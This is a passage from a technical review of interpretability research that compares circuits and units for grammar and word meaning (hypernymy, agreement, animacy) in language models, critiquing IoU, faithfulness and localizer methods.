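$$\frac{0.71}{3.00} \approx 0.24$$

A low IoU can therefore hide a lot of sharing. The number of shared edges follows from the IoU and the two sizes:

$$|A \cap B| = \frac{\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}} \, \big(|A| + |B|\big)$$

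At the overall median IoU of 0.11, two circuits that each contain 3% of the model's edges share about 20% of their edges. If one contains 0.71% and the other 3.00%, the larger circuit includes just over half of the smaller one's edges.

This matters for hypernymy because its circuit is large. Hanna and colleagues list four tasks with large circuits (hypernymy, IOI, colored objects and entity tracking), the same four that were grouped together by overlap. Large circuits can have a high IoU with each other but not with small ones, so their lists of IoU scores will tend to look alike whatever the circuits do. The hypernymy circuit may have been grouped with the other three mainly because of its size.

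Circuit size doesn't fully explain the overlap. If IOI, entity tracking and colored objects had circuits of equal size, an IoU of 0.27 would mean that any two of them share about 43% of their edges, far more than expected by chance. These three tasks probably share a mechanism, but their link to hypernymy remains doubtful.

Recall, the share of one circuit's edges that another circuit contains, avoids the limit on IoU but favors large circuits, which tend to contain more of everything. Hypernymy's circuit covers much of many functional circuits, but they cover little of it. The small circuits for agreement and gendered pronouns are largely contained in most of the others. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits contain them, the formal tasks grouped together, but greater-than was among them and the two capital tasks were loosely attached.

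Researchers could avoid both problems by calculating IoU between circuits of equal size, such as the top 1% of edges for each task. Differences in IoU would then no longer come from differences in size. However, some of these circuits would fall well short of 85% faithfulness, so the comparison would cover only the most important parts of each mechanism.

### Tasks without language

All the functional tasks use English prompts, so their circuits might include components that process language in general. Formal and functional circuits would then overlap even if the reasoning happened in other components. Neuroscientists can sometimes avoid this problem by showing people pictures, which isn't possible with a text-only model.

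Hanna and colleagues therefore added two tasks with no linguistic structure. In one, Llama-3 8B completes sums such as "25 + 3 =". They ran this task only on Llama because models tokenize numbers differently. In the other, called Echo, the prompt gives two solved examples and then four random tokens, and the model must repeat the last token. The circuits for these tasks have an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal circuits, only slightly below the median of 0.11 for ordinary functional tasks. So most of the overlap between formal and functional circuits seems to have little to do with language.

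Echo overlaps slightly more with hypernymy, IOI, colored objects and entity tracking than with the other tasks. Echo uses random tokens, which have no categories, so the edges it shares with hypernymy can't be specific to word meaning. Those edges may help move information about an earlier token to the end of the prompt, which both tasks require. But these four tasks are again the ones with large circuits, and circuit size alone could explain the greater overlap.

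### The MLPs in every circuit

The researchers collected the components and edges that appear in all of the circuits. Every MLP in the model is in every circuit, and almost all of the shared edges run from one MLP to another, even though attention heads far outnumber MLPs. Llama-3 8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs.

Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". The shared edges run through the whole depth of the model, so they can't be explained by a shared early stage alone, such as one that assembles pieces of words, which the researchers had considered as a possibility.

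The backbone's function is unclear. A component that does the same thing on both prompts scores zero, so the MLPs in the hypernymy circuit must respond differently to "roses" and "diamonds". One MLP can contain thousands of neurons, and different neurons may respond to flowers, plural nouns and years. The same MLP would then appear in every circuit but do a different job in each.

The backbone also seems to explain little of the overlap, although Hanna and colleagues conclude that it drives overlap more than anything else. When they excluded it, the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, and the same pairs of tasks remained the most similar. For a single pair of circuits, removing shared edges would cause that drop if those edges made up about a tenth of the overlap.

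The researchers also report that excluding the backbone cut the circuits to half their size or less, which doesn't fit either. Edges common to all circuits must be in the agreement circuit, which contains 0.71% of the edges on average, so removing them would leave the colored-objects circuit with at least 2.29% of the edges, down from 3.00%. Perhaps the researchers removed every edge that touches a shared MLP, which would be a much larger set. In the example with two equal circuits, the removed edges would then make up a little over half of the overlap. But they would also make up at least half of each circuit, so edges that involve MLPs would hardly be more likely to be shared than any others.

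### Running one circuit on another task

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. By this measure, the formal tasks look more alike. The median is 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional tasks. Between a formal and a functional task, it is 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

The researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits perform them best. All five formal tasks, including hypernymy, formed one cluster. Greater-than, IOI, colored objects and entity tracking formed another, and the two capital tasks formed a third. The split among functional tasks is consistent with the hypothesis, which doesn't require them to resemble each other.

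Circuit size matters here too, but less. The hypernymy and colored-objects circuits are both large and do best on other tasks, but the entity-tracking circuit is also large and does poorly on them.

The scores are very low, however. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on the clean prompts of an agreement task and −0.8 on the corrupted ones. A borrowed circuit with a faithfulness of 0.11 would score

$$-0.8 + 0.11 \times 1.6 \approx -0.62$$

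The model would still strongly prefer the wrong verb, since even having no preference would require a faithfulness of 0.5. The typical formal circuit therefore can't perform another formal task. It only moves the model slightly closer to the correct answer than a functional circuit does.

The result for hypernymy is compatible with the 2024 study of GPT-2 small. The grouping depends on which circuits can perform hypernymy, and in GPT-2 small the Capital-Country circuit reached a faithfulness of only 0.2 on that task. The hypernymy circuit did fairly well on Capital-Country, with a faithfulness of 0.61, but the grouping doesn't depend on that score.

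### Circuits of nodes and neurons

Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison with circuits made of whole components and with circuits made of neurons. "Neuron" here means one number in the vector that a component adds to the residual stream. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are a component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_u m$ is the slope of the task score with respect to that output, the estimated effects are

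$$\text{node: } (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_u m \qquad\quad \text{neurons: } (z'_u - z_u) \odot \nabla_u m$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors, which gives each neuron its own score. The node's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. If a node has two neurons with effects of +0.3 and −0.3, it scores zero and could drop out of a node circuit, even though both neurons would be strong candidates for a neuron circuit.

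Node circuits contain about 25% of the model on average, because including a component brings in nearly all of its connections. Neuron circuits take up a similar share. Neither type gave more support for a formal region than edge circuits did. Node circuits showed the same overlap pattern as edge circuits, while neuron circuits had low overlap in general, which fits the idea that tasks can use different parts of the same MLP.

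Cross-task faithfulness gave clearer results with nodes and neurons than with edges. In both cases, the formal tasks clustered separately from the functional ones, and formal circuits did noticeably better on formal tasks than on functional tasks. With nodes, the circuits for agreement and negative polarity items worked relatively well on each other's tasks, on gendered pronouns and on the wug test. These examples don't include hypernymy, so the strongest transfer between node circuits is among tasks that involve grammar. With neurons, the similarity was spread more evenly across the formal tasks.

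### Which measure to trust

Measuring overlap is closer to the method used in the brain research, where scientists locate the regions for two abilities and check whether they coincide. But Hanna and colleagues argue that a good measure should also reflect how much each part matters. If one edge accounts for most of a task and hundreds of others make tiny contributions, IoU counts them all equally. A circuit with only the important edge would have almost no overlap with the full circuit but could still perform much of the task.

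The researchers considered weighting each edge by its score. But EAP-IG ranks edges better than it estimates the size of their effects, and in early trials weighted measures gave nearly the same result for every pair of circuits. Running one task's circuit on the other task avoids this problem, because important edges improve performance more whatever their estimated scores. The researchers compare this to experiments in which people do two tasks at once. If performance suffers, psychologists infer that the tasks compete for the same resources.

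A high cross-task faithfulness score is good evidence that a circuit contains parts the other task needs, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the two mechanisms are distinct. Suppose two tasks each depend on a chain of three edges, and the chains differ only in the last edge. The circuits share two of four distinct edges, for an IoU of 0.5, but neither can perform the other's task because the information never reaches the output. Hypernymy and agreement could likewise share most of their early steps and still have a cross-task faithfulness near zero.

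Cross-task faithfulness, like ordinary faithfulness, favours circuits that leave out harmful parts, as Hanna and colleagues acknowledge. Such circuits score higher even though they contain less of the mechanism. The researchers consider this acceptable because a set of helpful parts shared by formal tasks would still be a formal network. The bias alone could produce the grouping only if circuits tended to leave out the harmful edges of tasks in their own group, which seems unlikely.

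Differences in scoring may also affect the clusters. Agreement, the wug test, hypernymy and greater-than use differences in probability, while the other tasks use differences in logits. But scoring probably isn't the main cause of the clusters, because they don't follow this division. Greater-than is with the functional tasks, and gendered pronouns are with the formal ones.

The 2025 version of the study also uses a single threshold, 85% faithfulness, and Hanna and colleagues say that another choice could change the results. A lower threshold would shrink the circuits to their strongest edges. Overlap between tasks would then rise if they share a few essential edges and differ in many minor ones, or fall if they share mostly weak edges.

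### One task for all of word meaning

The formal tasks might cluster together because most of them involve a similar lookup, which is a simpler explanation than formal competence. The model has to find a property of an earlier word, such as its number, gender or category, and choose a new word that fits. In IOI, entity tracking and colored objects, it has to pick out a word already in the prompt. A model with one mechanism for looking up properties and another for copying words would produce much the same clusters. The capital tasks are an exception, since they also require a property of an earlier word but form their own cluster.

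The formal tasks also don't fully separate grammar from word meaning. Hanna and colleagues class gendered pronouns as syntax, but to continue "The heroine went home because" with "she", a model has to use the fact that a heroine is female, which is part of the word's meaning. Similarity between the circuits for hypernymy and gendered pronouns could therefore come from word meaning alone. Agreement and the wug test are better comparisons, because the ending of "keys" marks its number and the invented word "trult" has no meaning.

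Hypernymy is the only task that represents lexical semantics, so the conclusion depends on how one classifies it. If it is formal, its low overlap with grammar counts against a single formal network, while its place in the formal cluster counts in favour. If it is world knowledge, both results have the opposite implication. A separation between formal and functional competence would then predict its link with IOI and entity tracking, but not its link with grammar. The separate cluster for capitals is some evidence that the models don't handle categories like other facts. Tasks about synonyms or antonyms, which depend less on knowledge of the world, would better test whether word meaning as a whole shares circuits with grammar.

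## What do other studies say about separating meaning from grammar?

The ten-task study has only one task about word meaning, and its two ways of comparing circuits give conflicting results about where that task belongs. Other researchers have studied the question using animacy, pronouns and individual units that respond to grammatical errors. None of them tested hypernymy, so their results provide only indirect evidence about it.

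### Animacy circuits

Animacy, or whether a noun refers to something living, is part of a word's meaning, but it also matters for grammar. For example, people tend to choose animate nouns as the subjects of sentences. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle looked for the circuits that lead four models to expect an animate noun. A clean prompt such as "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for an animate noun, such as "engineer". The corrupted prompt, "The bridge was flooded by the", calls for an inanimate one, such as "storm".

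GPT 5.4 generated the nouns and verbs for the prompts. The researchers kept only pairs in which Llama 3.3 70B rated both prompts as plausible and the key words were single tokens in every model. This left 9,532 pairs. Their score is the average logit of 400 to 450 words for people minus the average logit of a similar number of words for inanimate things. Most of these words are unlikely after any given prompt, so the score depends heavily on words the model would rarely produce.

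A model passes a pair if the score is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. The models passed 45% to 50% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers used only the pairs that the models passed to find and test the circuits, so the circuits describe about half of the data. The table shows the smallest circuits that reached 85% faithfulness. The shares are calculated from the number of connections and the size of each model.

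| Model | Connections in the circuit | Approximate share of the model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 12% | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 11% | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 2% | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 7% | 0.92 |

A connection here combines the query, key and value edges between two components. Counting those edges separately gives the GPT-2 small circuit about 3,100 edges, or almost 10% of the model's edges. That is more than the 2,000 edges in the hypernymy circuit, although the two studies measure faithfulness differently.

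The study mainly concerns word meaning and knowledge of events rather than the effect of animacy on grammar, since both prompts in a pair have the same passive structure. Punzo and colleagues mention that Li, Cong and Francis (2026) identified attention heads in GPT-2 small through which animacy influences the choice between active and passive sentences. Comparing those heads with the animacy circuit would show more directly whether meaning and grammar share components.

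The circuits show roughly how a verb leads to a suitable noun. The vectors for the two kinds of verb already differ before the first layer. Attention heads then carry information about the verb forward, and later MLPs contribute most directly to the final preference. In Llama, heads in layers 1 and 3 attend from "by" to the verb, and a head in layer 27 attends from "the" to "by". The attention patterns are nearly the same for both kinds of verb, so the difference must be in the information the heads carry. Hypernymy could work similarly, with heads carrying information about "rose" forward and later MLPs supplying "flower".

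Corrupting the 20 most important connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model. The most damaging of the other sets of 20 tested left it between 0.58 and 0.74. The models therefore need the top 20 for animacy, but these connections may not be specific to it. For example, the connection from the input to the first MLP is among the most important, and the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small also depends on it. Corrupting it gives the first MLP the wrong verb, which could harm any task that depends on the verb.

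The same problem affects the search for a backup circuit. After removing the top 20 connections and searching again, Punzo and colleagues found no circuit with faithfulness above 0.06. But a backup might need the same connection from the input as the main circuit, and removing it would then disable both.

### How much two animacy circuits overlap

Punzo and colleagues also tested the circuits on other versions of the task. In one, the models had to choose between names of people and names of things such as places and organizations, and the original circuits kept a faithfulness of 0.53 to 0.91. In another, the nouns stayed the same but the prompts came from BLiMP, a large collection of sentence pairs for testing grammar. The circuits preferred animate nouns on 95% of these prompts in GPT-2 small, but only 33% in Qwen.

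When both the prompts and the nouns changed, the circuits favoured words for people on 5% to 52% of prompts, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models. However, every BLiMP prompt in this test calls for a person, so a circuit that always favours words for people would get a perfect score. GPT-2 small's circuit fell from 95% to 5% when names replaced ordinary nouns after nearly identical prompts, so it may simply have favoured one list of words over the other whatever the prompt.

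The researchers then searched for new circuits using the names. The IoU between the new and original circuits was 0.68 in Gemma, 0.42 in GPT-2 small, 0.36 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama. Llama's value is low mostly because its new circuit is much smaller than the original. The new circuit has only 1,358 connections, and 1,272 of them are also in the original. Comparing sets of equal size raises Llama's IoU to 0.45.

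Repeating the original search with different samples of prompts gave an IoU of 0.8 to 1.0. Changing the type of noun therefore altered the circuits much more than changing the sample did, even though both versions test animacy. So a moderate IoU between a meaning task and a grammar task would be weak evidence that the model has separate systems for the two.

### Agreement heads that help with pronouns

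In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues compared twelve tasks in GPT-2 small, including three versions of subject-verb agreement and two pronoun tasks. For each component and task, they find the main directions in which the gradient with respect to the component's parameters varies between prompts. If the columns of $U_s$ and $U_t$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the directions for tasks *s* and *t*, the overlap is

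$$\text{overlap}(s,t) = \frac{\lVert U_s^\top U_t \rVert_F^2}{\min(\rho_s, \rho_t)}$$

where $\rho_s$ and $\rho_t$ are the numbers of directions and the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $U_s^\top U_t$. The overlap is 1 if one set of directions contains the other and 0 if the two sets are perpendicular. Unlike IoU, this can distinguish a component that does similar work for two tasks from one that matters to both in different ways.

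Zhang and colleagues used the overlaps to sort components into groups. They then restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with a group and measured how much this raised the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. The table shows the increase for three groups.

| Task | Two agreement heads | One component for countries | Nine general components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement (three versions) | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.74 to 1.79 |
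| Pronoun after a name ("Ronald said that") | 0.95 | −0.01 | 1.82 |
| Pronoun after an occupation ("The photographer wished that") | 2.20 | 0.02 | 4.51 |
| Country of a capital | 0.00 | 0.59 | 1.47 |
| Country of a person | 0.00 | 0.82 | 1.25 |
| Profession of a person | −0.01 | −0.11 | 1.11 |

The two agreement heads also raise the scores on both pronoun tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no group of components dedicated to pronouns, and they suggest that the model handles pronouns by combining components that serve other purposes. They add that the agreement heads matter more for pronouns than for agreement, but the tasks have different scales, and the general components also have their largest effect on pronouns that follow occupations. The agreement heads' effect is about half that of the general components on the pronoun tasks and 30% to 45% of it on agreement, so the difference is modest.

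This result bears on both syntax and lexical semantics. The same heads help with agreement, which depends on number, and with the pronoun tasks, which depend on the gender associated with a name or an occupation. But they have no effect on the tasks about countries and professions, so they don't seem to carry just any fact about a noun. They could specialize in properties of the subject that English grammar uses, such as number and gender, without handling word meaning in general.

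Of the twelve tasks, naming a person's profession is the closest to hypernymy, since completing "Hegel aspired to become a" with "philosopher" means saying what kind of person Hegel was. The agreement heads don't help with this task. This suggests that the model might not use them for hypernymy either, but "Hegel" is the name of an individual, not a word with a dictionary meaning.

The pronoun result calls for caution. The main table lists two heads in the agreement group, but the appendix lists four. A second group of three agreement heads helps with agreement but slightly lowers the pronoun scores. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the agreement group lowers the scores by 1.64 for pronouns after occupations and 0.72 for pronouns after names. Zhang and colleagues don't mark these drops as significant, and a random group of 22 components raises the same scores by 2.12 and 0.73. The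 pronoun tasks may therefore be sensitive to almost any restriction of the residual stream in that model.

### A language network in models

Another approach copies how neuroscientists locate the brain's language network. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences and lists of non-words and selected the units (single numbers in the model's internal vectors) that best distinguished the two. They then set those units to zero, which harmed the models' language performance more than zeroing the same number of other units, according to Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*.

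Mahowald and colleagues suggest defining formal competence as the computations in the human brain's language network. A similar network in a model would be a natural candidate for its formal competence. But contrasting sentences with lists of non-words can't separate meaning from grammar, because sentences have real words, grammatical structure and an overall meaning, and the lists have none of these. A unit that responds to only one of the three could still be selected, so the study bears on lexical semantics and syntax together. Adding lists of real words, and grammatical sentences made of non-words, would help to separate them.

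A more serious objection concerns outliers, which are units with much larger values than the rest. Zeroing them can damage almost any ability. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each component reads it. Suppose one unit has a value of 100 and all the others together form a vector of length 50. The total length is

$$\sqrt{100^2 + 50^2} \approx 112$$

Zeroing the outlier reduces the length to 50, so after rescaling every other value is more than twice as large as before. Later components then receive input unlike any in training. Language performance would fall, but arithmetic performance might fall too.

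Comparing the selected units with random ones doesn't rule this out. If a model has 100,000 units and 50 of them are outliers, a random 1% will contain half an outlier on average. A selection that happened to include ten outliers could do far more damage even if none of them specialized in language. A better comparison would use other units of similar size and test abilities that don't involve language.

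*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) extends the method to social reasoning and mathematics in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. It compares the selected units with random units and with the units least active during the task. The least active units are the opposite of outliers, so comparing against them doesn't answer the objection either.

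### Units for different kinds of agreement

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a similar method to study grammar specifically. They took seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and 67 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, each with 1,000 pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. For each phenomenon, they compared the size of every unit in the residual stream at the end of the two kinds of sentence, using

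$$t = \frac{\bar a_G - \bar a_U}{\sqrt{s_G^2/n + s_U^2/n}}$$

Here $\bar a_G$ and $\bar a_U$ are the unit's average absolute values on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, $s_G^2$ and $s_U^2$ are the variances, and *n* is the number of sentences of each kind. They selected the 1% of units with the highest *t*, which is 768 units in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 1,600 units each).

To check that the selection was stable, the researchers split each phenomenon's sentences in half and selected units from each half separately. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with 1% expected by chance. As a control, they randomly labelled half of a set of grammatical sentences "ungrammatical" and repeated the procedure. The overlap was 1.03%, and they argue that it would have been high if the method were simply selecting outliers.

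This control is weak because the overlap should be about 1% whether or not the real comparison selects outliers. The formula divides by each unit's own variability, so a unit's size alone doesn't raise its *t*. With random labels, an outlier is therefore no more likely to be selected than any other unit.

Another of their tests answers the objection better. Zeroing the selected units reduced accuracy on the matching phenomenon by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. Replacing the selected units' values with their averages instead of zeros also did more damage than doing the same to random units. If an outlier's value is large and mostly constant, replacing it with its average changes it little, so the remaining damage is harder to attribute to rescaling.

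The effect varies greatly between models. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by only 0.8 in DeepSeek. Excluding Gemma and Mistral, the average drop across the remaining five models was 3.9 points. This part of the study measured only the phenomenon used to select the units, so it doesn't show whether removing them leaves other abilities intact.

The main finding is that different kinds of agreement share units. The table shows the average proportion of selected units that two phenomena have in common.

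| Kind of agreement | Overlap within the same kind |
|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these keys") | 69% |
| Subject and verb ("the keys are") | 40% |
| Pronoun and the noun it refers to ("Ronald saw himself") | 23% |

Between these kinds of agreement, the overlap is still 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. An overlap of 20% between sets of equal size is an IoU of 0.11, so even related kinds of agreement mostly have different units. Several other categories of grammar, such as quantifiers, share hardly any units. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 phenomena.

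These models therefore don't use a single group of units for all of grammar, which makes a lack of overlap between word meaning and grammar harder to interpret. If agreement shares few units with other parts of grammar, its low overlap with hypernymy wouldn't show that the models process word meaning separately from grammar.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared grammar with meaning directly. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with words of similar length and frequency, and checked by hand that the new sentences were still grammatical. They selected units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. These units overlapped by 13% with the agreement units, somewhat less than the 15% to 23% overlap between units for different kinds of agreement. The researchers conclude that the agreement units respond mainly to syntax.

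But the 13% overlap between agreement units and units that respond to a change of word is also higher than the 6% to 8% overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. The researchers describe the test as only a first step towards separating meaning from grammar. Replacing a word changes much more than one relation between meanings, so the test provides little evidence about hypernymy specifically.

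Results from other languages support the idea that the units track grammatical structure. In Gemma, the units for agreement phenomena overlapped by an average of 10% between English and Russian, compared with 2% between English and Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement. Related languages often share vocabulary too, which could explain part of this pattern.

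### Why the methods can disagree

Selecting units, finding circuits and training probes can give different answers about the same model. One reason is that a single unit can carry several kinds of information. Suppose *n* is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, and *c* is 1 for an animate noun and −1 for an inanimate one. A model could store both properties in two units:

$$a = n + c, \qquad b = n - c$$

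Both units respond to number, and both respond to animacy. A method that selects units by their average response would find the same two units for both properties, an overlap of 100%. A probe could recover the properties separately, because

$$n = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

These two directions are perpendicular, so later components could read one property and ignore the other, even though both properties use the same units. The edge that carries *a* and *b* forward could still appear in the circuits for both properties, because each edge in an ordinary circuit carries a component's whole output. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that looking at units one at a time can miss structure of this kind.

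The methods also compare different inputs. One finds the agreement circuit by comparing two grammatical beginnings that call for different verbs, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". The other finds the agreement units by comparing complete grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A unit that detects the mistake in "The keys on the cabinet is" may respond only after the verb has appeared, too late to help choose it. A unit that records that "keys" is plural helps choose the verb, but its value at "keys" is the same whether the sentence ends in "is" or "are". The two methods could therefore correctly identify different parts of the model.

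Probes can detect information before the model uses it. In the animacy study, a probe could probably distinguish the two kinds of verb before the first layer, although the later MLPs have the largest direct effect on the answer.

The methods also differ in how much of the model they select. In their main analysis, Kryvosheieva and colleagues select 1% of units for every phenomenon, which makes overlaps easy to compare. But 1% may include irrelevant units for one phenomenon and leave out important ones for another. Circuit searches avoid this problem by letting circuit size vary, but the overlap between circuits then depends on their sizes.
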